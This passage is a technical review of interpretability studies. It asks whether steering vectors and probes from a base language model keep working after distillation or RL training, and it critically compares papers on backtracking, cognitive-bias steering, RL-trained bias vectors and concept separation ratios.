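They then added the base-derived vector to the distilled model's activations while it generated text, which clearly raised the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm". A second vector, computed from the distilled model's own activations on the same traces, had a comparable effect. Neither vector made the base model backtrack at any strength they tried. They plot these effects as curves and give no summary effect size.

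The base-derived vector and the distilled model's own vector had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, an angle of about 42 degrees. The base-derived vector still worked despite this difference. In the same pair of models, Tsatsos found that the safety direction rotated by 35 degrees, though the two angles are not strictly comparable because Tsatsos rescaled the activations first. If only the component along the distilled model's own vector mattered, a base-derived vector of equal length would have to be applied about 1.35 times (1/0.74) as strongly for the same effect. The published curves are too noisy to show whether such a difference exists.

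The vector had no effect on backtracking in the base model, which makes this an unusual kind of causal survival. Ward and colleagues conclude that both models represent something that tends to precede backtracking, but only the distilled model has learned to backtrack in response to it. They tested whether this something is uncertainty but got no clear answer. The result shows that the distilled model can still use a direction from its base model, but it doesn't show that distillation preserves a direction's existing effects. Testing that would require a vector that already changed the base model's behaviour.

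### Controls for the backtracking vector

The effect of the base-derived vector from layer 10 seems to depend on what later layers do with it, rather than on directly promoting the word "wait". Ward and colleagues checked this with the logit lens, which multiplies a vector by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores. This shows which tokens the vector would promote if no further layers processed it. The layer-10 vector did not promote "wait" or "but". Some vectors from later layers did, but they were worse at steering.

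Ward and colleagues also tested whether any disturbance would make the model hesitate. They compared the backtracking vector with five alternatives: the model's average activation, random Gaussian noise, a scaled-up copy of the current activation, and vectors computed from deduction sentences and from sentences that set up the problem. The backtracking vector produced far more "wait" tokens than any of them, but the noise also raised the count somewhat, and they observed informally that the output with noise stayed coherent and backtracked more. A distilled model may have learned to reconsider when its activations are unusual, in which case part of the vector's effect would not depend on its exact direction.

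The word count is also an imperfect measure of backtracking. GPT-4o judged 63% of the sentences flagged by the keyword method to be real backtracking without steering, but only 48% at the highest strength in this check. GPT-4o may have been too strict, because Ward and colleagues read flagged sentences themselves and judged about 83% to be real backtracking. Still, some of the increase under strong steering could be extra "waits" with no change of approach.

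The direction did not work well as a probe. It was active throughout the traces, including where the distilled model was not about to backtrack, and some backtracking happened without it. It steered the model only at moderate strengths, not at small ones. Ward and colleagues suggest that the direction is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking. They tested a single distilled model and describe their result as an existence proof.

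### A bias direction that failed to steer the distilled model

In the second experiment, the concept stayed readable but steering stopped working. For *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar wrote 470 test items covering 11 types of cognitive bias, including base-rate neglect (ignoring how common something is) and the conjunction fallacy (judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone). Their main measure was the lure rate, the share of items on which a model gives the tempting answer that the bias favours.

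They first compared models without steering:

| Models compared | Lure rate, instruction-tuned model | Lure rate, reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 33.2% | 25.5% |
| OLMo-3 32B Instruct and Think | 19.6% | 0.4% |

They fitted a linear probe on activations from before the model starts its answer, then steered by adding the probe's direction throughout generation. They tested this on the three bias categories where the models were most vulnerable. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the lure rate fell steadily from 69% at a strength of −5 to 31% at +5, a range of 37.5 percentage points before rounding, and no outputs became incoherent. In the distilled model, they tried four layers, including the one where its probe worked best. At layer 31, the lure rate varied by only 5.0 points and did not change consistently with strength.

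The distilled model was still highly vulnerable to bias on base-rate and conjunction items, so steering had room to show an effect. A linear probe could also separate the biased cases from the others. Ward and colleagues found the opposite in the same model, where a direction steered backtracking but was a poor probe for it.

The source model here was a chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B were trained separately from the Llama-3.1-8B base. If a vector works in the chat model but fails in the distilled model, chat training may have created the behaviour it controls, and distillation may have destroyed nothing. To tell whether chat training or distillation caused the difference, one would also have to test the vector in the base model.

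The meaning of the result also depends on which model the vector came from. Liu and Sreedhar describe it as a failure to transfer, but they steered at the layer where the distilled model's probe peaked, which suggests that they fitted a probe to that model too. If they steered with the distilled model's own direction, the vector's age does not explain the failure, because this way of steering did not work even with a vector fitted to that model.

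The steering strength could explain part of the failure. Liu and Sreedhar used a fixed scale that they did not calibrate to each model's activations. A shift of 5 units can be large or trivial, depending on the size of the activations at that layer. In additional tests focused on the final answer, steering again had no effect, but it also barely changed the model's output probabilities on the prompt, which suggests it was too weak in those tests. By contrast, Venhoff and colleagues scaled each vector to the average size of the activations at its layer before steering the distilled models.

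The right layer and strength for steering may also depend on the bias. *CogBias* (2026) reports that steering reduced biased behaviour by 26% to 32% in tests of three language models on a separate benchmark. Biases in judgment and information processing needed strong steering in early layers, while social biases and biases in response style needed only weak steering in the middle layers. Base-rate neglect and the conjunction fallacy would normally count as biases in judgment, so weak steering at layer 31, close to the end of the network, could fail to reduce them.

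A chat model answers soon after the point where Liu and Sreedhar measured their direction, but a distilled model may write a long chain of reasoning first. They found that a linear probe's ability to separate the cases changes over the course of the reasoning, so a vector that stays the same at every token may match the model's representation at one point and miss it later.

Prompt format can also affect whether a direction transfers. Liu and Sreedhar tested Qwen-3-8B, which answers with or without a reasoning phase depending on a setting in the prompt. Directions measured before generation in one mode did not transfer to the other. Both modes use the same weights, so a difference in training cannot explain the failure. Prompt format may also have affected the Llama comparison if the chat model and the distilled model received differently formatted prompts.

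Liu and Sreedhar conclude only that a fixed vector that controls one model can fail in a related distilled model, and that better-calibrated or time-varying steering might still succeed. Given the alternative explanations, the result is a good reason to retest a steering vector after distillation, but only weak evidence that distillation damages concept directions. The steering comparison covers only the Llama pair, so it provides no evidence about the OLMo-3 models. Those models would also be difficult to use, because a lure rate of 0.4%, or about 2 items out of 470, leaves almost nothing for steering to reduce.

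### Steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning

A researcher can train a steering vector by RL instead of computing it from labelled text. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze all the weights of a model, added one trainable vector at the end of each layer, and trained these vectors by rewarding correct answers to mathematics questions. The algorithm, RLOO, resembles GRPO but does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and each vector has 4,096 numbers, so the method trains 131,072 numbers, about 0.0016% of the model's parameters.

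They compared each steered model with one whose weights were all trained with the same kind of RL. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, on six mathematics benchmarks. The last column, gap recovered, is the share of the gain from full training that the vectors achieved.

| Starting model | Untrained | Vectors only | All weights trained | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3 | 23.2 | 22.7 | 102% |
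| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2 | 36.4 | 37.1 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1 | 42.3 | 41.3 | 107% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1 | 33.9 | 33.6 | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8 | 43.3 | 43.5 | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7 | 26.1 | 26.1 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 | 68% |

The vectors matched full training except on Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison slightly favored the untrained models, because they always chose the most probable next token while the trained models sampled. With sampling, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored only 14.3% in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026). The gain from full training looks much larger against that score, but the vectors still recovered about 97% of it in the paper's runs.

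Some of this gain comes from changing the first word of the model's answer. Sinii and colleagues trained only the last layer's vector in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and closed about half of the gap to full training. The vector mainly made the model start its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the equivalent word was "Step", with a weaker effect. Vectors in the middle layers raised accuracy further and are harder to explain.

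Adding a vector is also a mild change from the point of view of a concept direction. Suppose a concept's two classes have average activations $\mu^{+}$ and $\mu^{-}$ at some layer, and RL adds the same vector $s$ to every activation there. The new mean difference is

$$(\mu^{+} + s) - (\mu^{-} + s) = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}.$$

The direction does not rotate. As in the earlier example of a uniform shift, every score from a transferred probe moves by the same amount, $w \cdot s$, so the probe keeps its AUC but its threshold may be wrong. Bottman and Oblomkov's fixed probe showed a similar pattern, although RL had trained more than added vectors in their study.

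This calculation is exact only at the layer where the vector is added. Later layers are nonlinear, so the same vector can cause different changes for different texts. Sinii and colleagues measured how closely the change at each token matched the average change in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The cosine similarity was at least 0.8 one layer later and stayed above 0.3 in all the layers after that. The change therefore becomes less uniform further from where the vector is added, and concept directions in the later layers could rotate.

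The result also applies to models with frozen weights, whereas the RL-trained models in this comparison had all their weights changed. Sinii and colleagues show that added vectors can produce most of the same improvement in accuracy, but not that full RL changes a model's activations by adding vectors. Two models that both score 43% on the same benchmarks can still represent truth or harmfulness quite differently.

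### Moving RL-trained vectors between related models

Sinii and colleagues also tested whether these vectors worked in related models by inserting the full set trained on one model into another from the same family. In the table, 1 means the inserted vectors helped as much as vectors trained on the receiving model, and 0 means no improvement.

| Base model and its relative | Base model's vectors in the relative | Relative's vectors in the base model |
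|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B and its Instruct version | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B and its Math version | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and its Instruct version | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and its Math version | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its Instruct version | 0.74 | 0.28 |

The middle column is more relevant here because it shows how well a base model's vectors work after further training. These vectors kept between about a third and nearly all of their effect. They transferred better to the Instruct models than to the Math models, which suggests that extra training on mathematics changed the models' response to these vectors more than chat training did. Transfer between two descendants of the same base could fail completely. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse, with a score of −0.34.

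That last result is relevant to Liu and Sreedhar's experiment, which also compared two descendants of one base model, because it suggests that a vector can work in one descendant and harm the other even when neither is a reasoning model.

The scores are shares of a gain, so a high score can correspond to a small improvement. In the earlier paper, vectors trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised its accuracy by 4.4 points, so a score of 0.74 would correspond to only about 3 points. A vector can also transfer without representing an abstract concept. For example, it may just make both models start their answers with a word that improves their accuracy.

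These results suggest that steering vectors often keep part of their effect after ordinary further training. They do not allow a comparison between distillation and RL, because none of the models steered with vectors from related models was a distilled or RL-trained reasoning model.

### Testing a base-model vector after reinforcement learning

Ward and colleagues tested their base-derived vector only in a distilled model, although they describe their finding as being about "reasoning fine-tuning" in general. Liu and Sreedhar's steering comparison also used a distilled model, and Sinii and colleagues trained new vectors and did not test existing ones in an RL-trained model. These experiments therefore provide no RL result to compare with Ward and colleagues' distillation result.

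Models for this test already exist. SimpleRL-Zoo includes an RL-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, and DeepSeek made a distilled version from the same base. One could add Ward and colleagues' vector to both and count how often each backtracks. But if the vector didn't increase backtracking in the RL-trained model, the result would be hard to interpret. The vector has no effect in the base model, and in Tsatsos's preliminary run the SimpleRL-Zoo models had barely changed from their bases on short prompts. The RL-trained model, like the base, might never have learned to backtrack in response to the vector.

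A better choice would be a vector that already steers the base model, such as the truth direction that Marks and Tegmark used in LLaMA-2. A researcher could add it to the base, distilled and RL-trained models at the same strength relative to each model's activation size, and measure how much of its effect on the base model remains in the other two. Repeating the test with a vector fitted to each model would show whether any loss occurs because the old direction no longer works well or because the model has become harder to steer.

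## Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base with steering vectors

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff and colleagues steered the base models of both distilled and RL-trained reasoning models to see how much of the reasoning models' accuracy they could reproduce. According to the abstract of the 2026 version, steering closed about 76% of the accuracy gap for RL-trained models but only 11% for distilled ones.

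This large difference between the two training methods suggests that RL leaves more of the base model's mechanisms in use. But the experiment tests whether directions in the base model can produce the new behaviour, not whether an old probe or steering vector still works in the new model.

### Sorting reasoning into categories

The method, which Venhoff and colleagues call constructive model diffing, separates the difference between a base model and a reasoning model into a set of steering vectors and a classifier. Each vector makes the base model perform one kind of reasoning step, and the classifier determines when each step should happen. Adding both to the base model produces a hybrid, whose accuracy can be compared with that of the reasoning model.

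To find the kinds of reasoning step, they had each reasoning model answer questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They split the traces into sentences, averaged the activations over each sentence, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. These autoencoders have between 5 and 15 features, compared with tens of thousands in the dictionaries from the previous sections. With so few features, and at most three active in any sentence, the autoencoder in effect clusters the sentences. A language model then read examples from each cluster and wrote a title and description for it.

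The distilled and RL-trained models have noticeably different categories. Those for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B include "Self-Checking" (for example, "Wait, hold on, is that correct?") and "Expressing Uncertainty", and the distilled Qwen models have similar ones. Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B and Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, two of the RL-trained models, have ten categories each. These are steps such as "Substitution and Computation", "Listing Given Data" and "Answer Declaration", which a base model often writes anyway when asked to work step by step. None is about doubt or self-correction, so the hybrids for the two groups had to reproduce different behaviors.

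### Training a vector for each category

Venhoff and colleagues did not compute these vectors as mean differences. They trained them. For each category, they took sentences from the reasoning model's traces and searched for the vector $v$ that made the base model most likely to write them:

$$\min_v \; -\sum_t \log \pi_{\mathrm{base}}\big(c_t \mid q, c_{<t};\; h \to h + v\big).$$

Here $q$ is the question, $c_t$ is a token of the target sentence, and $h \to h+v$ means adding the vector $v$ to the base model's activations at one layer, about 37% of the way through the network. This is the distillation loss from the first section, except that training changes only $v$.

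To choose the training sentences, they first took the 8,192 that most strongly activated the category, then kept the 2,048 to which the base model assigned the lowest probability. This concentrates training on sentences that the base model would not have written on its own.

Training a category vector can find any direction that makes the base model produce the target text. The base model may represent the concept along a different direction, and may never use the trained one in ordinary operation. A successful category vector is therefore stronger evidence about what the base model can be pushed to do than about its concept directions as defined at the start.

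### How the hybrid writes one token

Venhoff and colleagues published a first version of the paper in 2025 and changed parts of the procedure for the 2026 version. In the 2025 version, with QwQ-32B as the reasoning model and Qwen2.5-32B as the base, the hybrid wrote each steered token as follows:

1. QwQ-32B read the question and everything the hybrid had written so far.
2. The sparse autoencoder, applied to QwQ-32B's activations at layer 27 of 64, gave a score to each of ten categories. The highest score decided the category, for example "Planning Next Steps".
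3. The vector for that category was added to Qwen2.5-32B's activations at several strengths, from 0.5 to 1.0. A general "bias" vector, trained on randomly chosen reasoning traces, was added as well.
4. Each strength gave a candidate for the next token. QwQ-32B compared the candidates, and the hybrid kept the one that QwQ-32B found most probable.
5. The chosen token joined the text, and the process started again.

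On MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, this hybrid steered about 98 of the 920 tokens in an average answer, and the base model wrote the rest without steering.

In step 4, the reasoning model also helps to pick the words, so it has more influence than the phrase "deciding when" suggests. Venhoff and colleagues argue that so few vectors could not hold the answers to hundreds of problems. That argument is less convincing because the reasoning model's choices can also carry information. For the smaller base models, the team tried ten strengths and five ways of choosing which earlier tokens to steer, so the reasoning model in QwQ-32B's role could choose among as many as 50 candidates for a single token.

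In the 2026 version, a small neural network sets the steering strength, and the hybrid steers only where the base and reasoning models disagree. The reasoning model must still run alongside the base model throughout, so the hybrid is a research tool and not a way to get a reasoning model with less compute.

### Gap recovered in the 2026 version

The main measure is the gap recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{hybrid accuracy} - \text{base accuracy}}{\text{reasoning model accuracy} - \text{base accuracy}}.$$

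Venhoff and colleagues tested nine pairs of base and reasoning models. Four of the reasoning models were RL-trained and four were DeepSeek-R1-Distill models. The paper classes the ninth, QwQ-32B, as mixed. The average for the RL-trained models was about 76%.

The 11% in the abstract slightly overstates the result for distillation. The four distilled pairs average about 8.5%, calculated from the paper's results for each pair. Using the lower figure makes the difference between the methods slightly larger.

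Most of the pairs do not allow a clean comparison because their base models differ. Of the two 1.5B reasoning models, Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B comes from Qwen2.5-1.5B, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B comes from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra pretraining on mathematics. The three reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B deserve the most weight because they share a base. The table shows their MATH500 results in both versions of the paper.

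| Reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-32B | Training | Gap recovered, 2026 version | Gap recovered, 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL only | 59.8% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation only | 14.8% | 57.1% |
| QwQ-32B | Mixed | 14.3% | 91% |

With the base held fixed, the 2026 hybrid recovered about four times as much of the gap for the RL-trained model as for the distilled one. This difference is still large but smaller than the ninefold difference between the two group averages. The comparison includes only one model of each type at this size, so it cannot separate the effect of the training method from the effects of other differences between the two projects.

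### Why the two versions disagree

The same two reasoning models scored very differently in 2025. QwQ-32B fell from 91% to 14.3%, and the distilled model from 57.1% to 14.8%. Both comparisons use the same base model and benchmark, so most of the change must come from how the hybrid was built and evaluated. This is a serious reason for caution, because changes to the method moved the result for one pair by more than the difference between RL and distillation in the 2026 comparison.

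The paper's conclusions also changed. The 2025 version presented the results as evidence that training teaches a model when to use skills it already has, and suggested the same might be true of distillation. An intermediate abstract counted five RL-trained models and four distilled ones, so QwQ-32B was apparently still in the RL group. The 2026 version put it in its own category. If it had stayed with the RL-trained models, the 32B comparison would have included one RL model with high recovery and one with low recovery.

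The 2025 results for all five pairs show how sensitive the measure is. GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

| Base and reasoning model | MATH500: base, hybrid, reasoning model | Gap recovered, MATH500 | GSM8K: base, hybrid, reasoning model | Gap recovered, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and R1-Distill | 66.2%, 68.4%, 78.6% | 17.7% | 83.8%, 80.8%, 80.8% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B and R1-Distill | 27.8%, 29.6%, 79.8% | 3.5% | 37.8%, 63.4%, 83.4% | 56.1% |
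| Qwen2.5-14B and R1-Distill | 58.6%, 75.4%, 86.4% | 60.4% | 90.8%, 93.0%, 94.2% | 64.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B and R1-Distill | 59.4%, 74.6%, 86.0% | 57.1% | 92.6%, 94.4%, 94.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 63.4%, 84.4%, 86.4% | 91% | 92.6%, 94.8%, 96.4% | 57.9% |

On GSM8K, the hybrid for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B recovered more of the gap than the one for QwQ-32B, the reverse of the order on MATH500. But the GSM8K gap for the distilled model is only 2.2 points. If the test used 500 problems, as scores in steps of 0.2 suggest, that gap is 11 problems, and the 81.8% recovery is 9 of them.

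The search settings also affected the results. When Venhoff and colleagues tried fewer steering strengths and windows, recovery on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-14B dropped from 60.4% to 38.8%, and the Llama-3.1-8B hybrid did worse than its unsteered base. The wider search may have helped because it included gentler steering, which the Llama hybrid used for most of its steered tokens, or because it gave the reasoning model more candidates to choose from.

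Ordinary noise is a smaller problem. Qwen2.5-32B scored 59.4% on MATH500 in one row of the table and 63.4% in another. Using the higher figure for the distilled pair would lower its recovery from 57.1% to about 50%. Noise of that size makes the difference between 14.8% and 14.3% in the 2026 version meaningless, but it could not explain why both are so far below 59.8%.

### How much depends on the right vector at the right time

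If RL teaches a model when to use its existing skills, the hybrid's accuracy should depend on applying the right vectors at the right moments. Venhoff and colleagues tested this in 2025 on their best case, Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ-32B on MATH500. The last column is calculated from their accuracies.

| What steered the base model | Accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.4% | 0% |
| Bias vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
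| Bias vector and random directions | 77.2% | 60% |
| Bias vector and randomly chosen categories | 77.8% | 63% |
| Bias vector and the correct categories | 84.4% | 91% |

The bias vector alone accounts for 13.4 of the 21 points gained. Adding category vectors at random moments, or random directions at the right moments, made almost no further difference. The remaining 7 or so points required the correct vectors at the correct times, which supports the paper's account, but only for about a third of the gain.

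The bias vector mostly seems to change how the model writes. In a language model's comparison of 500 pairs of answers, the unsteered base model wrote terse numbered steps and often jumped straight to a formula. With the bias vector, it restated the problem, explained why each step was needed and checked intermediate results. Some of these changes could well improve accuracy, but a single vector applied throughout can't control when each one happens.

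In the 2026 version, hybrids that applied randomly chosen categories recovered 20% to 28% of the gap. That is well below the 76% average for RL-trained models, so choosing the right category matters more than it did in the 2025 version. The 20% to 28% is also more than the distilled hybrids recovered on average with the correct categories. Steering that ignores what the model is doing can apparently reproduce some of an RL-trained model's advantage.

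Sinii and colleagues trained steering vectors by RL and also recovered most of the gain without changing the weights, which supports the RL half of Venhoff and colleagues' claim. Sinii and colleagues did not try to reproduce a distilled model, so their work has no bearing on the half about distillation.

### Does distillation install new mechanisms?

Venhoff and colleagues infer that RL mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms that its base already has, while distillation installs new ones. They cite the difference in gap recovered and the much lower training loss that the category vectors reached when the target sentences came from purely RL-trained models. The paper's lay summary goes further, saying that distilled models learned "genuinely new skills".

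They describe the two findings as independent, but the hybrids use the same category vectors. If training fails to find good vectors for a distilled model, the loss will be high and the hybrid will also perform badly. We would therefore expect the two findings to agree whether the mechanisms are missing from the base model or training failed to find them.

Venhoff and colleagues concede that the search may fail on distilled targets. It looks for a single vector, at a single layer, that works for every sentence in a category. A base model that can check its own work might still need changes at several layers, or changes that depend on the context, before it does so. Nasvytis (2025) began an outside replication with the smallest distilled pair, described in *Reproducibility Report for ‘Base Models Know How to Reason’*. The loss fell steadily for the three vectors he trained, so the search made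 progress there, but the report is unfinished and has no hybrid results.

Differences in writing style could also explain the loss. The loss on a piece of text is the sum of two parts:

$$\text{loss} = \underbrace{H(p)}_{\text{unpredictability of the text}} + \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{base}+v})}_{\text{mismatch with the steered base}},$$

where $p$ is the reasoning model's distribution over next tokens. RL reinforces answers that the model itself sampled, starting from the base, so an RL-trained model tends to write text that its base already finds fairly probable. The mismatch may be small before any vector is added. A low final loss would then show that the sentences were easy for the base model, and not that the vector had switched on a reasoning mechanism. Choosing the sentences the base found least probable reduces this problem but does not remove it, because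 the most surprising sentences from an RL-trained model may still be less surprising than those from a distilled one. How far the loss falls from its starting value would be a better measure.

Style could affect the hybrids in the same way. A base model needs much less help to write "Substitute the values into the formula" than to keep up thousands of tokens of hesitation and self-correction in DeepSeek-R1's manner. The 2026 experiments also limited answers to 2,048 tokens, which probably suits the shorter style better. QwQ-32B fits this explanation. It was not distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but it also writes in an exploratory style (an example in one of its categories begins "Alternatively, maybe"), and its recovery was as low as the distilled model's. It also fits the authors' explanation if the non-RL part of its training installed new mechanisms.

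A researcher could test these explanations by distilling Qwen2.5-32B on answers written by Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B and then building a hybrid for the distilled model. The style of the target text would be the more likely cause if recovery stayed near 60%, and imitation itself would be more likely if recovery fell to around 15%.

Differences in the size of the accuracy gap also make the percentages hard to compare, because the same improvement is a larger share of a smaller gap. In the 2025 results on GSM8K, steering raised Llama-3.1-8B by 25.6 points, the largest gain on either benchmark, which was 56.1% of the gap. A gain of 1.8 points for Qwen2.5-32B was 81.8% of the gap. The measure fails for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, where the distilled model was worse than its base. The hybrid had exactly the same accuracy as the distilled model, which the formula would score as 100% but the paper reports as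 0%. Gap size affects the averages over all nine pairs more than it affects comparisons among the three 32B models, which share a base and a benchmark.

Recovery also rises with size among the distilled models in the 2026 version. If distillation always installed new mechanisms, there would be no obvious reason for this. Larger base models may already have more of the mechanisms that distillation would otherwise have to build, or it may be easier to find clean steering vectors in them, which is what Venhoff and colleagues suggested about their 2025 results. Either way, the result for a distilled model depends on its base as well as on how it was trained. (Differences in training data and amount of training affect the comparison too, and a later section covers them.)

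Ward and colleagues' vector induced backtracking in the distilled model but not in its base, which gives some support to the idea that distillation changes more than timing. The direction already existed in the base model, so distillation must have changed what later layers do with it. It is reasonable to call that change a new mechanism.

Working hybrids are fairly good, direct evidence that base models can reproduce much of what RL adds. The claim about distillation rests on hybrids that failed, and a hybrid can fail for several reasons. The 32B comparison makes it likely that distilled models are harder to rebuild from their bases with this method, but it does not establish that their reasoning skills are new.

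### What this implies for old probes and vectors

Recovering a large share of the gap does not guarantee that probes from the base model still work, because accuracy depends on what a model writes, and many different internal arrangements can produce the same text. Suppose RL training rotated every activation by the same large angle and adjusted the weights to compensate. The model would give the same answers, and a hybrid would recover just as much of the gap, but a probe from the base model would be reading the wrong direction and could fail completely.

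A base model's probe can still work on a reasoning model even when steering the base recovers little of the performance gap. Both Venhoff and colleagues' study and Tsatsos's include DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Steering the base recovered only 14.8% of the distilled model's advantage on MATH500, yet the base model's probe for harmful requests worked as well on the distilled model as on the base. Distillation may have added new mechanisms to this model, but it preserved the information that the probe uses.

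The results are more relevant to steering. If RL mostly changes when a model uses its existing mechanisms, the later layers should respond to a given direction much as they did in the base model, so a steering vector from the base model should keep its effect. If distillation changes the mechanisms, those vectors should be less reliable. Venhoff and colleagues did not test this prediction, because they steered only the base models. The test proposed at the end of the previous section would do so. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B would suit it because they share a base model.

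## Training the same model by both methods and measuring named concepts

The released models compared so far differ in training data, length of training and much else besides the training method. A cleaner experiment is to train one copy of a model by SFT and another by RL on the same problems, then measure the same concepts in both. Elcock, Shen and colleagues did this for seven concepts in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026). SFT brought the two classes closer together for several concepts, including refusal and power-seeking, while RL left the distances largely unchanged.

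This is some evidence in favour of RL. But Elcock and colleagues measured how far apart the classes were, not whether the same direction still separated them, so the result does not show whether an old probe would work. Their SFT runs also used short reference solutions instead of the long traces used in distillation.

### How the matched runs worked

Elcock and colleagues started from the chat versions of four models: Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained all the weights on either MATH, which contains competition mathematics problems, or TACO, which contains programming problems with unit tests. In the SFT runs, the models learned to reproduce the reference solutions. The RL runs used GRPO, and the reward was the usual one for correct answers in mathematics and the fraction of unit tests passed in programming. For the two 3B models, they also ran SFT with a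 KL penalty at three strengths.

The seven concepts were refusal, sycophancy, stereotyping, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), self-awareness, power-seeking and coordination with other AI systems. The refusal direction came from comparing harmful with harmless prompts. The other directions came from pairs of similar texts with opposite endings, such as a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic reply. Each direction was the mean difference between the two classes in the residual stream at the last input token, before the model wrote anything, at the layer where the classes were easiest to tell apart.

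Their measure is the separation ratio:

$$r = \frac{\lVert \mu^{+} - \mu^{-} \rVert_{\text{after training}}}{\lVert \mu^{+} - \mu^{-} \rVert_{\text{before training}}}.$$

A ratio below 1 means that training moved the class means closer together, which Elcock and colleagues call compression. They report that SFT significantly changed the distances for refusal and power-seeking, while those for stereotyping and coordination stayed comparatively stable. The RL runs largely kept their original distances. The ratios for each concept are plotted, but the paper gives numbers only for refusal in Qwen2.5-3B after training on MATH. The lowest of these is 0.87, from a run with a weak KL penalty.

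The unevenness across concepts is informative. If SFT had simply made all activations smaller, every concept would have shrunk by a similar amount.

Behaviour changed in a similar pattern. Elcock and colleagues tested behaviour on 15 metrics, from refusing harmful requests to following formatting instructions. For each model and metric, they averaged the change over the two training tasks, which gave 60 results. They then used an equivalence test to sort these into clear shifts, changes within 5 percentage points, and undecided cases.

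| Result over 60 model–metric combinations | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute change | 4.96 points | 1.53 points |
| Clearly shifted | 18 | 3 |
| Equivalent to the starting model | 32 | 47 |
| Undecided | 10 | 10 |

All three clear shifts under RL occurred in Llama-3.1-8B. Of the 60 SFT changes, 28 were improvements and 30 were deteriorations, but a large improvement in behaviour may be as disruptive to reusing a probe as a large deterioration.

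### What the separation ratio leaves out

The ratio compares two lengths, so it cannot detect rotation. The earlier $\cos\theta$ rule for a rotated direction assumed an unchanged length. If the length also changes by a factor $r$, the separation left along the old direction is

$$r\cos\theta$$

times the original. A fixed reader, such as a transferred probe or a projection onto the old direction, depends on this product. The next table applies the formula to the same example as before, with $d' = 2$ and a starting AUC of 0.92 for a probe along the original mean difference.

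| What training does | Separation ratio | Separation kept along the old direction | Old probe's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns the direction by 60°, same length | 1.00 | 50% | 0.76 |
| Shortens it to 0.87, no turn | 0.87 | 87% | 0.89 |
| Shortens it to 0.87 and turns it by 35° | 0.87 | 71% | 0.84 |
| Shortens it to 0.87 and shrinks the spread within each class equally | 0.87 | 87% | 0.92 |
| Doubles its length and turns it by 60° | 2.00 | 100% | 0.92 |

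The first row has a perfect separation ratio and the worst probe. In the second row, the direction has not turned, and the probe loses only 0.03. The fourth row shows that even real compression can be harmless if the texts within each class also move closer together.

A ratio near 1 after RL could therefore mean that the direction stayed in place or that it rotated a long way. A large rotation seems unlikely in runs whose behaviour changed so little, but the ratio is not evidence against it. Likewise, a ratio of 0.87 after SFT does not show that the old probe failed, since old probes kept nearly all of their AUC on Tsatsos's distilled models despite a clear rotation. To settle this for these runs, Elcock and colleagues would need to also report the angle between the two mean differences or the AUC of the old direction on the new model.

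Choosing a fixed reader or one fitted to the new model can greatly change how far the model appears to have moved. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) gives an example with a direction called the Assistant Axis. In one SFT model, the average position moved by only about 0.06 standard deviations along the fixed axis, but by about 0.63 along the axis estimated from the trained model.

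### Separation and behaviour

Elcock and colleagues also compared the change in each concept's separation with the change in the matching behaviour, across trained models and checkpoints.

| Concept | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | −0.95 | −0.98 to −0.88 |
| Refusal | +0.81 | +0.54 to +0.92 |
| Self-awareness | +0.81 | +0.60 to +0.93 |
| Sycophancy | −0.78 | −0.91 to −0.49 |
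| Stereotyping | +0.69 | +0.38 to +0.88 |
| Corrigibility | +0.65 | +0.29 to +0.85 |
| Coordination | +0.57 | +0.19 to +0.82 |

All seven remain significant after correcting for testing seven concepts. The distance between the classes is therefore probably related to something that matters for behaviour, so an unusual change in it would be a good reason to retest the model.

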